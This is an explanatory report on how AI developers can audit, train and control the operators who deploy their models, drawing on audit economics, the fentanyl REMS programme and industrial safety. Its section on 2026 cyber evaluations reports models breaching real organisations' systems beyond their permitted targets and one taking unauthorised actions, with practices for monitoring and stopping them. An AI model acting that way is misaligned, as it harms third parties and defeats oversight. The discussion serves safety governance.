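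## How far can audits of operators be trusted?

A developer can't tell from traffic alone whether a nurse reads the results of a clinic's triage product. To find out, somebody has to examine the clinic and the software firm that built the product. Such an audit is useful only if the auditor can discover what happens and is willing to report it.

An auditor's willingness to report problems depends a lot on who chooses and pays it. The developer can send its own staff, who know the model and the rules, but they may be reluctant to find a reason to cut off a large customer. The operator may also hesitate to open its records to a developer that sells a competing product.

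Alternatively, the operator can hire an outside firm and send the developer the report. This costs the developer almost nothing, but it gives the auditor a conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $100,000 from an operator over the next five years, and would lose that income if it wrote a critical report. If someone exposed a false report, the auditor would lose its licence, worth $1 million. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. Operators can also shop around, so strict auditors lose business to lenient ones.

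Operators could pay into a common fund whose managers assign the auditors, instead of hiring auditors themselves. An auditor would then not lose work by writing a critical report, provided that the managers don't answer to the operators.

### Paying auditors from a common fund

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested central payment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that typically cost around $800 to do properly, so many auditors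 probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new audit system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

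Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, while repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. This suggests that the old payment arrangement caused the false reports more than the character of the firms did.

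About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group explain part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk if auditors reported honestly.

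Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. They did find that reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The repeat readings probably mattered too. If an auditor files five false readings and each has a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that a recheck falls on at least one of them is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

This is well above the 10% needed to keep the self-interested auditor honest, as long as the people doing the rechecks are honest.

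*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found that who paid made less difference in audits that multinational brands use to check working conditions in the factories they buy from. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. But all the audits came from one auditing company, so the 8% can't include the effect of factories dropping a strict company for a lenient one. The brand also nearly always decided who paid. A developer that lets operators pay for audits could therefore limit this bias by choosing the auditor itself.

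### Which auditors find more?

Short and colleagues examined 16,795 audits conducted between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors checked for problems such as child labor, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and reported 6.5 violations on average. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so its lasting features, such as its industry, can't explain the differences they found.

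| Audit team | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| One member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All women, compared with all men | About 6% more |
| Men and women, compared with all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more of the auditing company's courses | About one more per audit |
| The longest-serving member had more years at the company | More, but by a smaller amount with each year |
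| One member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |

A returning auditor may look mainly for the problems found last time, or may have become friendly with the factory's managers. Interviews with auditors suggested that the gender difference arises partly because factory workers are mostly women and speak more openly to other women. Managers at the auditing companies mostly considered language and availability when they put teams together. Several said that sending the same person back saves time, so a developer that insists on a new auditor each year should expect to pay a little more.

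These results are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. The auditing company didn't assign its teams at random, and nobody repeated the inspections to see which reports were accurate. A team that reports more violations may be more observant or just stricter. Auditors also reported fewer violations at each successive audit of a factory, almost three fewer at the fourth than at the first. As with repeated ship inspections, the drop doesn't prove that conditions improved.

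### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed 260 people. The factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions, 22 days earlier. The Italian company RINA issued the certificate after a local subcontractor carried out the audit, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a report by ECCHR, a legal advocacy group that works with the victims' families.

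The audit wasn't especially short. RINA said that it ran from 22 June to 5 July and included ten days on site, according to Newsline's *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail*. RINA wrote in its audit report that the factory had enough fire extinguishers and fire buckets.

But the building had barred windows and only one open exit, according to a press report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. In Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory*, the chairwoman of the victims' association, whose son died in the fire, said the factory had no working fire detection system and that escape routes were blocked or missing. The audit also seems to have missed problems with pay and hours. The Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network, citing the New York Times, reports that workers earned a third of the legal minimum wage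 and that many never appeared on the factory's books.

RINA maintains that the factory met the standard during the audit and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. That could be true of the extinguishers. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed them only on days when auditors visited. If so, the auditors accurately recorded what they saw but reached the wrong conclusion. RINA's explanation is less convincing for the missing detection system, which the factory is unlikely to have had in July and removed by September.

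More days on site wouldn't have solved the problems that workers and ECCHR describe. Workers told the New York Times that they had been forced to lie to auditors who represented foreign buyers, so asking them might not have helped. ECCHR criticises private audits in general for announcing visits in advance and for failing to interview workers away from the factory, where they could talk freely.

RINA also had little to lose. ECCHR argues that certificates create a lot of trust, while the companies that issue them face almost no legal risk. In 2018, survivors and their allies filed a complaint against RINA with Italy's contact point for the OECD's rules on business conduct. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have provided payment to the families and required it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

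### From findings to improvements

Even an accurate audit only produces a report. Whether anyone acts on it depends on what the operator stands to lose and whether the operator can fix the problems the audit found.

*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) studies the enforcement of a factory safety law in Bangladesh. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 people, the government required factories to run safety committees of workers and managers. Many factories didn't comply properly, so a group of 29 foreign clothing buyers, including Walmart and Target, decided to enforce the law on their suppliers. Their problem resembled a developer's, since they wanted safety standards in workplaces that other companies ran.

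Boudreau randomly divided 84 factories into two groups, and the buyers enforced the law in one group first. The buyers gave committee members a little training, then monitored the factories for six months through compulsory reports, emails, phone calls and visits.

Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, mainly because the committees met more often and assessed more risks. An index of physical safety and safety awareness improved by 0.16 standard deviations. The share of workers who sought care at the factory clinic fell by 15–16% in the 62 factories with usable records. Boudreau found no sign that output per worker fell, and could rule out a drop of more than about 3.4% with 95% confidence. Wages and employment didn't fall noticeably either. Four or five months later, the factories were still complying better, but their advantage in safety was no longer statistically significant.

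Recorded injuries rose slightly, although clinic visits suggest the factories had become safer. Boudreau attributes the rise to more reporting of minor injuries. An auditor who judged a clinic by its number of reported AI errors could similarly mistake more reporting for lower safety, and penalise the clinic that took errors most seriously.

The gains went mostly to well-managed factories. Badly managed ones didn't improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A developer that audits a badly run software firm may therefore get an accurate list of problems that the firm doesn't know how to solve.

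A threat can still help if the operator is able to improve. Boudreau cites research by Amengual and Distelhorst, which found that suppliers to the clothing company Gap improved their compliance after a failing audit grade if the grade came with the threat of smaller orders.

### What would an auditor check at a clinic?

An audit of the triage product would have to cover both the software firm and the clinic. At the firm, the auditor would check whether the running product matches the approved one, whether the logs are complete, and how staff handle errors. At the clinic, the auditor would check whether nurses actually review the results and are competent to do so. Both organisations could stage some of this evidence for a visit more easily than the rest.

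| What to examine | Easy to prepare | Harder to stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed configuration | A copy of the model's instructions and settings | Test cases sent through the live product |
| Human review | A written procedure | Invented cases with the wrong category, mixed into the nurse's normal work |
| Logs | Records that the firm selects | Records that the auditor selects, compared with the host's count of requests |
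| Incident handling | A policy and a list of past incidents | A real complaint, followed from the patient to the repair |
| Staff competence | Training certificates | A nurse's explanation of decisions on unfamiliar cases |

Suppose the auditor adds 20 invented patients to the nurse's queue over three months, each with a category that is plainly too low. If the nurse corrects 12 of them and approves the other eight, the review is missing 40% of these serious errors. The test doesn't put anyone at risk, since none of these patients exist. Because it is spread over three months, the clinic also can't prepare by putting an extra nurse on duty for one day.

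Logs let an auditor check what happened on days when nobody was visiting, which a factory inspector can rarely do. But the software firm keeps the logs and could delete some. If the company hosting the model counted 100,000 requests and the firm's log contains 91,000, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 9,000. Logs also contain private medical details, so the auditor might have to read them at the clinic with the names removed.

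The auditor should also test the whole product, because faults can arise between parts that each work properly. The model might classify a patient correctly while the firm's software cuts off the end of a long message, so that the nurse never sees the words "chest pain". Testing the model alone wouldn't find this fault. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how aircraft certification deals with such faults by requiring tests at the level where they would occur. The paper also argues that the people using a system are part of it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, partly because the pilots hadn't been trained to counter errors in the control software.

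### Most AI audits stop at the developer

Davis and colleagues searched for research on AI audits that look beyond the model, to how its parts, users and surroundings work together. Of the 2,791 documents they screened, only 58, about 2%, qualified. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit method or discussed one in theory instead of applying an existing one. About a third concerned healthcare, so a clinic would have more to draw on than most operators. They searched in November 2024, and the number of such papers had been growing every year, so there are probably more now.

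Davis and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI assess the model, while 3% assess the full system. Even a full-system audit may not cover an operator, since the system may be the developer's own product.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. It calls for outside auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, with access to staff and confidential records. The audits would cover how the developer makes decisions, protects its models and uses them internally. The proposal doesn't set out how to audit a clinic or a software firm that builds on one of those models.

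Several of their ideas would work for operators, however. They define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit relied on the company's own claims. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. If an auditor only read the triage firm's answers to a questionnaire, the audit would rank very low on any such scale.

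Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days. An auditor might approve the triage product based on a particular model, a set of instructions and four hours of nursing time a day. If the clinic later cut nursing time to one hour, the approval would lapse. The developer would need to know about the cut, so its contract should require the operator to report such changes.

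To limit conflicts of interest, the proposal calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators of AI models can already have this conflict, because some are paid by the developers they assess or sell them other services. Gujarat also had rules on rotation and decertification, but they achieved little while plants still chose and paid their auditors. The most promising part of the proposal may therefore be a body that audits the auditors, which Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up. It could repeat a random share of the auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did.

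Developers have taken only small steps towards auditing their customers. Mistral AI can send an auditor to some customers who run resold models on their own machines, and OpenAI can test the apps that other companies offer inside ChatGPT. Neither right clearly extends to observing how a customer's staff work, such as the nurses in a clinic. The published terms also don't show how often either company has used these rights.

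### Choosing whom to audit

The obvious objection to auditing every operator is cost. If a developer has 10,000 operators and each audit costs $20,000, annual audits would cost $200 million. Most of that would be spent on firms that could do little harm, such as a shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours.

The developer could instead audit operators in proportion to the harm they could cause. In this hypothetical example it sorts them into three groups and picks at random within each:

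| Risk | Operators | Share audited each year | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as medical triage | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Medium, such as tutoring | 1,800 | 5% | 90 |
| Low, such as shop enquiries | 8,000 | 0.75% | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.5% | 250 |

The 250 audits would cost $5 million. Repeating part of the work in a fifth of them, at $5,000 each, would add $250,000. A common fund could cover both with an average levy of $525 per operator, with heavy users paying more than light ones.

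The software firm in the hospital example complies only if its chance of being caught and cut off is above 10%. Suppose an audit finds a missing clinician check 60% of the time, and the developer cuts off the firm in half of those cases. With a 50% chance of an audit, the overall chance is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%,

so the firm complies. In the medium-risk group the same sum gives 1.5%. An operator there with $2 million to lose would follow a rule only if it cost less than $30,000, and the developer would have to rely more on monitoring.

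The developer could also get more from each audit by acting on every serious breach it finds, since audits that lead to nothing waste money and operators will eventually notice. It could then halve the number of high-risk audits, saving $1 million, and the software firm would still face a 15% chance of losing the model.

Sorting operators by risk can fail because an operator may describe a medical product as a general chatbot to stay in the low-risk group. A developer that hosts the model can compare this description with the product's traffic. It can also move an operator to a higher-risk group after a complaint, a change of owner or an unusual run of alerts.

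The 60 random audits of low-risk operators provide another, limited check. If they find no serious breaches, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the group are committing one, but 5% is still nearly 400 firms. If auditors catch only 60% of breaches, the upper limit rises to about 8%, or 650 firms. To reduce that uncertainty, the developer would have to pay for more random audits of firms that are probably harmless.

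## Can a developer train operators to meet its standards?

If an audit finds that a clinic's nurses are approving wrong triage results, the developer has to work out why. If the nurses never learned what to look for, they need training, and threatening to cut off the clinic won't provide it. The developer could even require a clinic's staff to complete training and pass a test before the clinic can use the model. US law already lets the government impose a similar requirement on the makers of dangerous medicines.

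### Certified to prescribe fentanyl

A drug manufacturer depends on doctors to choose the right patients and on pharmacists to catch mistakes. In 2007 Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require manufacturers to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for some risky drugs (Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues, 2013, *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*).

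One especially restrictive REMS covers fast-acting fentanyl, an opioid that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth. The FDA approved it only for sudden flare-ups of cancer pain in "opioid-tolerant" patients, meaning people who have already taken opioids around the clock for at least a week. In anyone else, any dose could cause life-threatening breathing problems. The programme began in March 2012 and worked roughly like this:

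1. Prescribers and pharmacists enrolled, and certified that they understood the drug's risks and who could take it.
2. The prescriber and the patient signed an agreement on the conditions for using the drug.
3. An enrolled pharmacy dispensed it.
4. The manufacturers, acting through a joint industry group, surveyed prescribers, pharmacists and patients. They reported to the FDA after six months, after a year, and annually from then on.
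5. If someone broke the rules, the manufacturers could warn them, suspend them or remove them from the programme.

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 4,877 pages of FDA documents to see how well this worked. The training succeeded, judging by the surveys. After a year, 87% of the prescribers who responded knew that the drug was unsafe for patients who weren't opioid-tolerant, and after five years 92% did. The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed that 65% was adequate.

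But insurance claims, which record what pharmacies dispensed, showed that the drug was going to many patients who shouldn't have been getting it. In the four-year report, 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) hadn't filled a prescription for enough opioids in the week before. A year later the share was between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product.

Ignorance of the rule probably explains only a minority of these cases. In the four-year survey, 40 of 310 prescribers, or 13%, believed they could give the drug to patients who weren't opioid-tolerant. If those prescribers had an average number of patients, none of them tolerant, they would account for 13 of the 51 percentage points, or about a quarter.

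Both figures are uncertain. The manufacturers invited more than 8,000 prescribers to that survey and closed it after about 300 replies, so those who answered may have known the rules better than the rest. Claims data can also miss opioids that patients bought with cash, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to check their method.

Some prescribers deliberately went against the training. About a third said they gave the drug to opioid-tolerant patients with chronic non-cancer pain, which the law allows but the training materials advised against. When the manufacturers asked why, they most often said that the drug worked, that it worked quickly, and that other medicines had failed. The FDA wasn't sure whether it was seeing "a knowledge deficit or a disagreement with how these medicines should be used". Another course might help with a knowledge deficit but probably not with a disagreement.

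### What the manufacturers and the FDA did

Under the manufacturers' plan for dealing with rule-breakers, prescribing to a non-tolerant patient was a breach. Yet the manufacturers never reported a case or removed a prescriber for it, even in the report that counted 12,916 such patients. They looked for breaches in sources such as calls to the programme's call centre, where doctors were unlikely to report themselves. Removing a prescriber would also have cost the manufacturers sales.

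The FDA mostly asked for more data:

| When | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| After the first-year report | Replaced the prescriber's statement "My patient is opioid tolerant" with a statement that the prescriber understood the definition |
| August 2014 | Asked the manufacturers to track prescribing to non-tolerant patients |
| August 2015 | Asked for an analysis of insurance claims |
| November 2016 | Asked for a more detailed analysis |
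| December 2017 | Concluded that the programme wasn't meeting its overall goal, and asked for further analysis |
| December 2020 | Approved a stricter programme |

The first of these changes weakened the programme. The FDA agreed to it after the manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted doctors' judgement. A doctor who signed the old statement for a patient who wasn't tolerant had made a false claim about that patient, but the new statement would be true whoever the patient was.

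Caleb Alexander, who co-wrote the study, said that the FDA and the manufacturers "overly relied on surveys" (Medical Xpress, 2019). In March 2019, after an advisory committee had met and the study had come out, the FDA announced that it would add requirements (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*). It approved the stricter programme on 23 December 2020, almost exactly five years after the manufacturers had reported the 51% figure.

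The safety programme for immediate-release fentanyl still requires certification, and RelayHealth (2021) told pharmacies that they would have to complete the education programme, pass the knowledge test and enrol again. But the programme now also collects evidence about each patient. Prescribers have to document a patient's tolerance with every prescription for use outside hospital, according to FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*. Pharmacies have to check whether that tolerance has changed each time they dispense the drug, and these patients have to join a registry.

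The original version may still have helped. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* covers patients' first prescriptions from 2010 to 2014. Before the programme, an average of 30% of these went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by 22.5% when the programme began, which would take it to about 23%, and then by about 2% a month. The study compares the periods before and after, so other changes in how doctors prescribed opioids could explain part of the fall. Its figures also aren't directly comparable with the 51%, which is a share of patients over a different period.

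A developer that certified clinics to use a triage model could easily repeat the FDA's mistake. Asking a clinic to confirm that it understands the need for a nurse's review checks only the clinic's knowledge. If the clinic has to record which nurse reviewed each result, and when, the developer or an auditor can compare the records with the number of patients. The manufacturers had access to equivalent records in insurance claims, but didn't use them to find the prescribers responsible.

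### Cyanide for gold mines

Gold mines use cyanide to dissolve gold out of ore. They use up the cyanide, so they keep needing deliveries, and the supplier can refuse any of them.

The main private standard is the International Cyanide Management Code. Under the International Cyanide Management Institute's *Signatory and Certification Process* (2022), mining companies, cyanide producers and transporters join by signing the Code, paying fees and naming the sites they want certified. A site already operating then has three years to complete the inspection part of its first audit. A signatory can therefore be running a mine that no Code auditor has visited, so a careful supplier should ask for the certificate of the mine it would supply.

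Training is one of the Code's principles, alongside worker safety and emergency response. The International Cyanide Management Institute's *Guidance for Mines* (2018) is meant for both mines and auditors, so a mine can train its staff on the points an auditor will check. This helps mines that want to comply, but also those that only want to appear compliant during an audit.

Customers can also impose requirements on their suppliers. The *Cyanide Compliance Checklist* (2019) from Guyana's mining regulator, GGMC, covers whether a mine's contract requires its cyanide transporter to be certified. It also covers whether the mine has records of every producer, transporter and storage site that handled the cyanide on its way there. A hospital could ask a software firm for a similar record of every company that handles its patients' data.

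Suppliers also train their customers. Cyanco, which calls itself the world's largest supplier of sodium cyanide, says in its newsletter that it provides mines with safety training and equipment. A supplier could go further and inspect a new customer's site before the first delivery. Its engineer might check the storage tank and gas alarms, watch the crew unload a tanker filled with water, and ask the crew what they would do if a worker collapsed. If the crew made mistakes, the supplier could train them and come back a week later.

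The inspection will achieve little if the mine expects the cyanide to arrive anyway. A supplier that cares only about money will refuse an unprepared customer when

profit on the delivery < chance of an accident × cost of the accident to the supplier.

Suppose a delivery earns the supplier $40,000, and an untrained crew has a 1-in-500 chance of a spill. If a spill would cost the supplier $30 million in claims and lost business, the expected loss is $60,000 and refusing makes sense. If the mine and the river below it would bear most of the damage and the supplier would lose only $10 million, the supplier's expected loss is $20,000. The supplier then has a reason to deliver, and the mine can probably work this out.

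Refusing to supply an unprepared mine achieves little if a competitor will supply it, as with a rejected tanker. A refusal is more credible when the main producers all require the same certificate, and when the supplier's safety staff, not its sales staff, decide whether a site is ready. The threat also depends on how soon a refusal takes effect. A mine with thirty days of cyanide in its tank can ignore a refusal for most of a month, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can refuse the next request.

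### Two safety systems on one rig

Training an operator in the supplier's procedures is harder when the operator already has its own. On an offshore drilling rig, the oil company and the rig's owner each have a safety system, and people from both work side by side. One company might let any worker stop a job, while the other requires a supervisor's approval. A bridging document settles such differences before work starts by stating whose procedure applies to each task and who makes the final decision.

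On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). BP had designed the well. Transocean owned the rig, carried out BP's plan and employed most of the people on board, as ISHN explains.

BP and Transocean did have a bridging document, but Insurance Journal (2012) reports the board's preliminary finding that it was minimal and dealt only with six personal safety issues. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, which usually injure one or two workers, while process safety concerns the control of dangerous materials, here oil and gas under high pressure. A rig can go years without a fall and still be close to a blowout. The investigators found that both companies and the regulator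 had concentrated on measures of personal safety. Transocean responded that it was pleased the board had recognised its "ongoing commitment to personal safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

More training in either company's manual wouldn't have closed the gap between the two. The manuals also had limited influence on the work. ISHN reports that both companies had stricter risk policies than the rules required but didn't follow them on the rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) discusses the lack of written Transocean procedures and work instructions at the well. It also describes as a missed opportunity management of change, the practice of reassessing the risks whenever a plan changes.

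The crew also didn't receive a useful warning in time. In December 2009, four months before the disaster, oil and gas had flowed up a well onto another Transocean rig, in the North Sea. The board thought the lessons from that incident could have helped at Macondo.

A federal inquiry in 2011 put most of the blame on BP but found that Transocean and another contractor, Halliburton, had also fallen well short, according to PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* (2011). BP remained responsible for its well even though it had contracted out the drilling.

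### The misconfigured tests of 2026

AI developers hand over some of their most dangerous work too. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could carry out cyberattacks, often by asking it to break into a fictional company inside a closed simulation. The developer usually removes some of the model's normal safeguards to measure what it can do. Several developers hired the same Tel Aviv company, Irregular, for these tests.

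In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Irregular had built the test environments and Anthropic had given the model its instructions. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

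In September Anthropic added a fourth incident that happened in January, in another test built by the same partner. It also acknowledged that none of the four sets of instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's account. Irregular made up a company name for one test and checked that nobody was using it, but missed a little-known website with that name. The model's instructions did include the addresses of the intended targets inside the simulation. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access and that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish a set of them.

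The two accounts don't fully agree. Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario, while Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different ones. Irregular may mean only the test with the unlucky name. The Record noted that Irregular's post didn't give the total number of incidents.

Meta's and OpenAI's models also reached the internet during Irregular's tests, and an Irregular spokesperson said that Meta's incident arose from the same problem as Anthropic's, according to ComplexDiscovery. Google also confirmed a case in September, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during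 cybersecurity test*. Google said it had told the three companies and the federal authorities but hadn't gone public because the model did no damage.

A contractor shared by several developers can spread a fault among them, but it can also warn them about it. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular warned Google within days. The January incident, though, had taken about seven months to find. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents it had disclosed.

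Later checks were unlikely to find the three incidents. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which led to the incidents. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking at least one of the six. Checking the internet connection before the tests would have taken far less work.

Nobody involved needed a basic course. Irregular's staff are specialists in computer security, and so are many of Anthropic's. What they lacked was something like a bridging document:

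| Point to settle | What happened | What the document could state |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Anthropic told the model it had none, but the environment was connected | Whether access is open, and who checks before each test |
| Permitted targets | Anthropic's instructions set no limits | A list of systems the model may touch |
| Fictional names | Irregular's check missed a real website | Who repeats the check before each test |
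| Monitoring | Neither company noticed at the time | Who watches the test and who can stop it |
| Warnings | Irregular's other customers learned of the problem only after Anthropic's review | How soon Irregular must tell them |

Irregular says it now plans something similar, and will work with its customers on a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions, so that both sides agree on them in advance. The schedule may also need to change. If a contractor has 48 hours to run thousands of simulations, a developer that wants more careful checks will have to allow time for them.

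### What Anthropic required before testing resumed

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July. On 31 August, it announced that outside testing had resumed and published a set of practices for testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices.

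By default, the testing environment must have no internet access, and someone must verify this before every test. The tester should also check that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target may start looking elsewhere. Every set of instructions must state what the model may and may not do. The tester must monitor the model during the test, stop it if it goes beyond those limits, and alert a person.

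A ban on internet access wouldn't have covered every case. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions. When a test of an unreleased model needs a connection, Anthropic now works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop the model if it leaves its permitted targets.

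These rules handle the division of work better than the old arrangement did, but they still rely on testers to keep their promise. The August post doesn't describe how Anthropic will check that testers follow the practices, although in July Anthropic had committed to "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors. The fentanyl manufacturers also had a detailed plan, but they never removed anyone. Anthropic could refuse to switch on the model for each tester until it receives the record of that tester's connection check.

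Anthropic also said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible rule even when a contractor made the mistake. A developer that treats a fault as the contractor's problem will probably wait for the contractor to fix it, and may never look for the same fault elsewhere.

### Does access depend on training?

Of Anthropic's published rules, the commitments it asks of testers most resemble the fentanyl programme's certification. They apply to a small group with access to unusually dangerous versions of its models. Anthropic says they don't apply to customers who use models, such as Claude Fable 5, that have the normal safeguards.

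Most businesses can get access to a model without any training. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer courses on using their models, but a software firm can start building on Claude as soon as it accepts Anthropic's terms online. A firm or clinic judges for itself whether its reviewers have the training or experience that Anthropic's usage policy requires. Security companies can get relaxed cyber safeguards without taking an exam.

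Courses may still improve safety, depending on what they teach. An engineer could learn to connect Claude to a patient database without learning that a qualified person must review each triage result. A hospital would learn little about a product's safety from a partner certificate that mainly tests whether someone can build a product.

A developer could offer a separate certificate for triage and refuse access to clinics without one. It should probably certify the nurses who do the reviews, not just their employer, because staff leave. If a clinic trains all its nurses once and a third of them leave each year, after two years only about 44% of the staff will have taken the course. Those who stay may forget some of it. In 2018 the FDA's advisers recommended more rigorous education for fentanyl prescribers partly because of "knowledge attrition".

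The cost of training could exclude small clinics, especially if each developer ran its own course. Developers could instead accept one shared certificate, much as oil companies share inspection reports. They would also have to decide what to do when a large customer failed the test. If they let it keep operating the system until it retook the test, smaller customers would soon expect the same.

### When a nurse knows the rule and breaks it

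A developer can find out whether training is likely to help by testing the same nurse in two settings. In the earlier audit example, an auditor slipped 20 invented patients with plainly wrong categories into a nurse's normal work, and she caught 12. Suppose she then reviews 20 similar cases in a quiet room with plenty of time.

If she catches 13, she probably doesn't recognise some of the warning signs, and a course could help a lot. If she catches 19, she knows what to look for, and better knowledge might have helped her catch about one of the eight errors she missed at work. The other seven misses probably have more to do with how she works, perhaps because the clinic gives her thirty seconds per patient. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

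The clinic may have a good financial reason to keep the nurse rushed. At $50 an hour, paying for one hour of nursing a day instead of four saves it $150 a day, or about $55,000 a year. The clinic will save that money whether or not the nurse has a certificate, so the developer would have to change the incentive. It could audit the clinic and cut it off if necessary, which would make rushing the nurse riskier, or design a faster way to review the results, which would reduce the saving.

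Training can change the clinic's incentives a little. A nurse who knows that the developer requires a meaningful review can tell her manager that thirty seconds isn't enough. If the manager ignores her, she needs someone else to report it to, just as a ship's master can contact a designated person ashore. The developer could give every nurse it trains a contact address. It would learn more about the missing reviews from one report that names the clinic and its staffing levels than from months of traffic.

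## What control remains when others modify the model or hold its weights?

After a nurse has learned to check a triage model, the software firm may train it further on the firm's own records, and she will then be checking a different model. The developer ran its safety tests on the earlier model, which the clinic no longer uses. The further training may have weakened the model's safeguards, as Williams and colleagues warn.

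What the developer can do about this depends on where the training happens and who keeps the result.

| | The customer trains the model through the developer's service | The customer holds the weights under a contract | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing customers | Yes | Yes, before delivery | No |
| Contract terms | Yes | Yes | A licence, which may bind only those who accepted it |
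| Built-in limits | The developer can test them after each training run | They last until the customer changes them | They last until somebody changes them |
| Monitoring and audits | Both | Audits, if the contract allows them | Only what modifiers publish |
| Training staff | Can be a condition of access | Can be a condition of delivery | Only as an offer |
| Withdrawal | Covers the modified model too | Covers future versions and support | Covers future versions |

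### Training on the developer's machines

The software firm in the hospital example might want its discharge letters in a particular style. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a process in which a customer uploads sample requests with the answers it wants, and OpenAI trains a customised version of the model on them. The customer must supply at least ten examples, and OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100. The firm can use the new version but never receives its weights, so OpenAI can still monitor the firm's use and cut off its access.

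The first check comes before training. Microsoft, an intermediary that offers the same kind of service, scans the customer's data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity level. It tells the customer which categories caused the failure, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job. OpenAI also blocks files with too many examples that break its usage policies.

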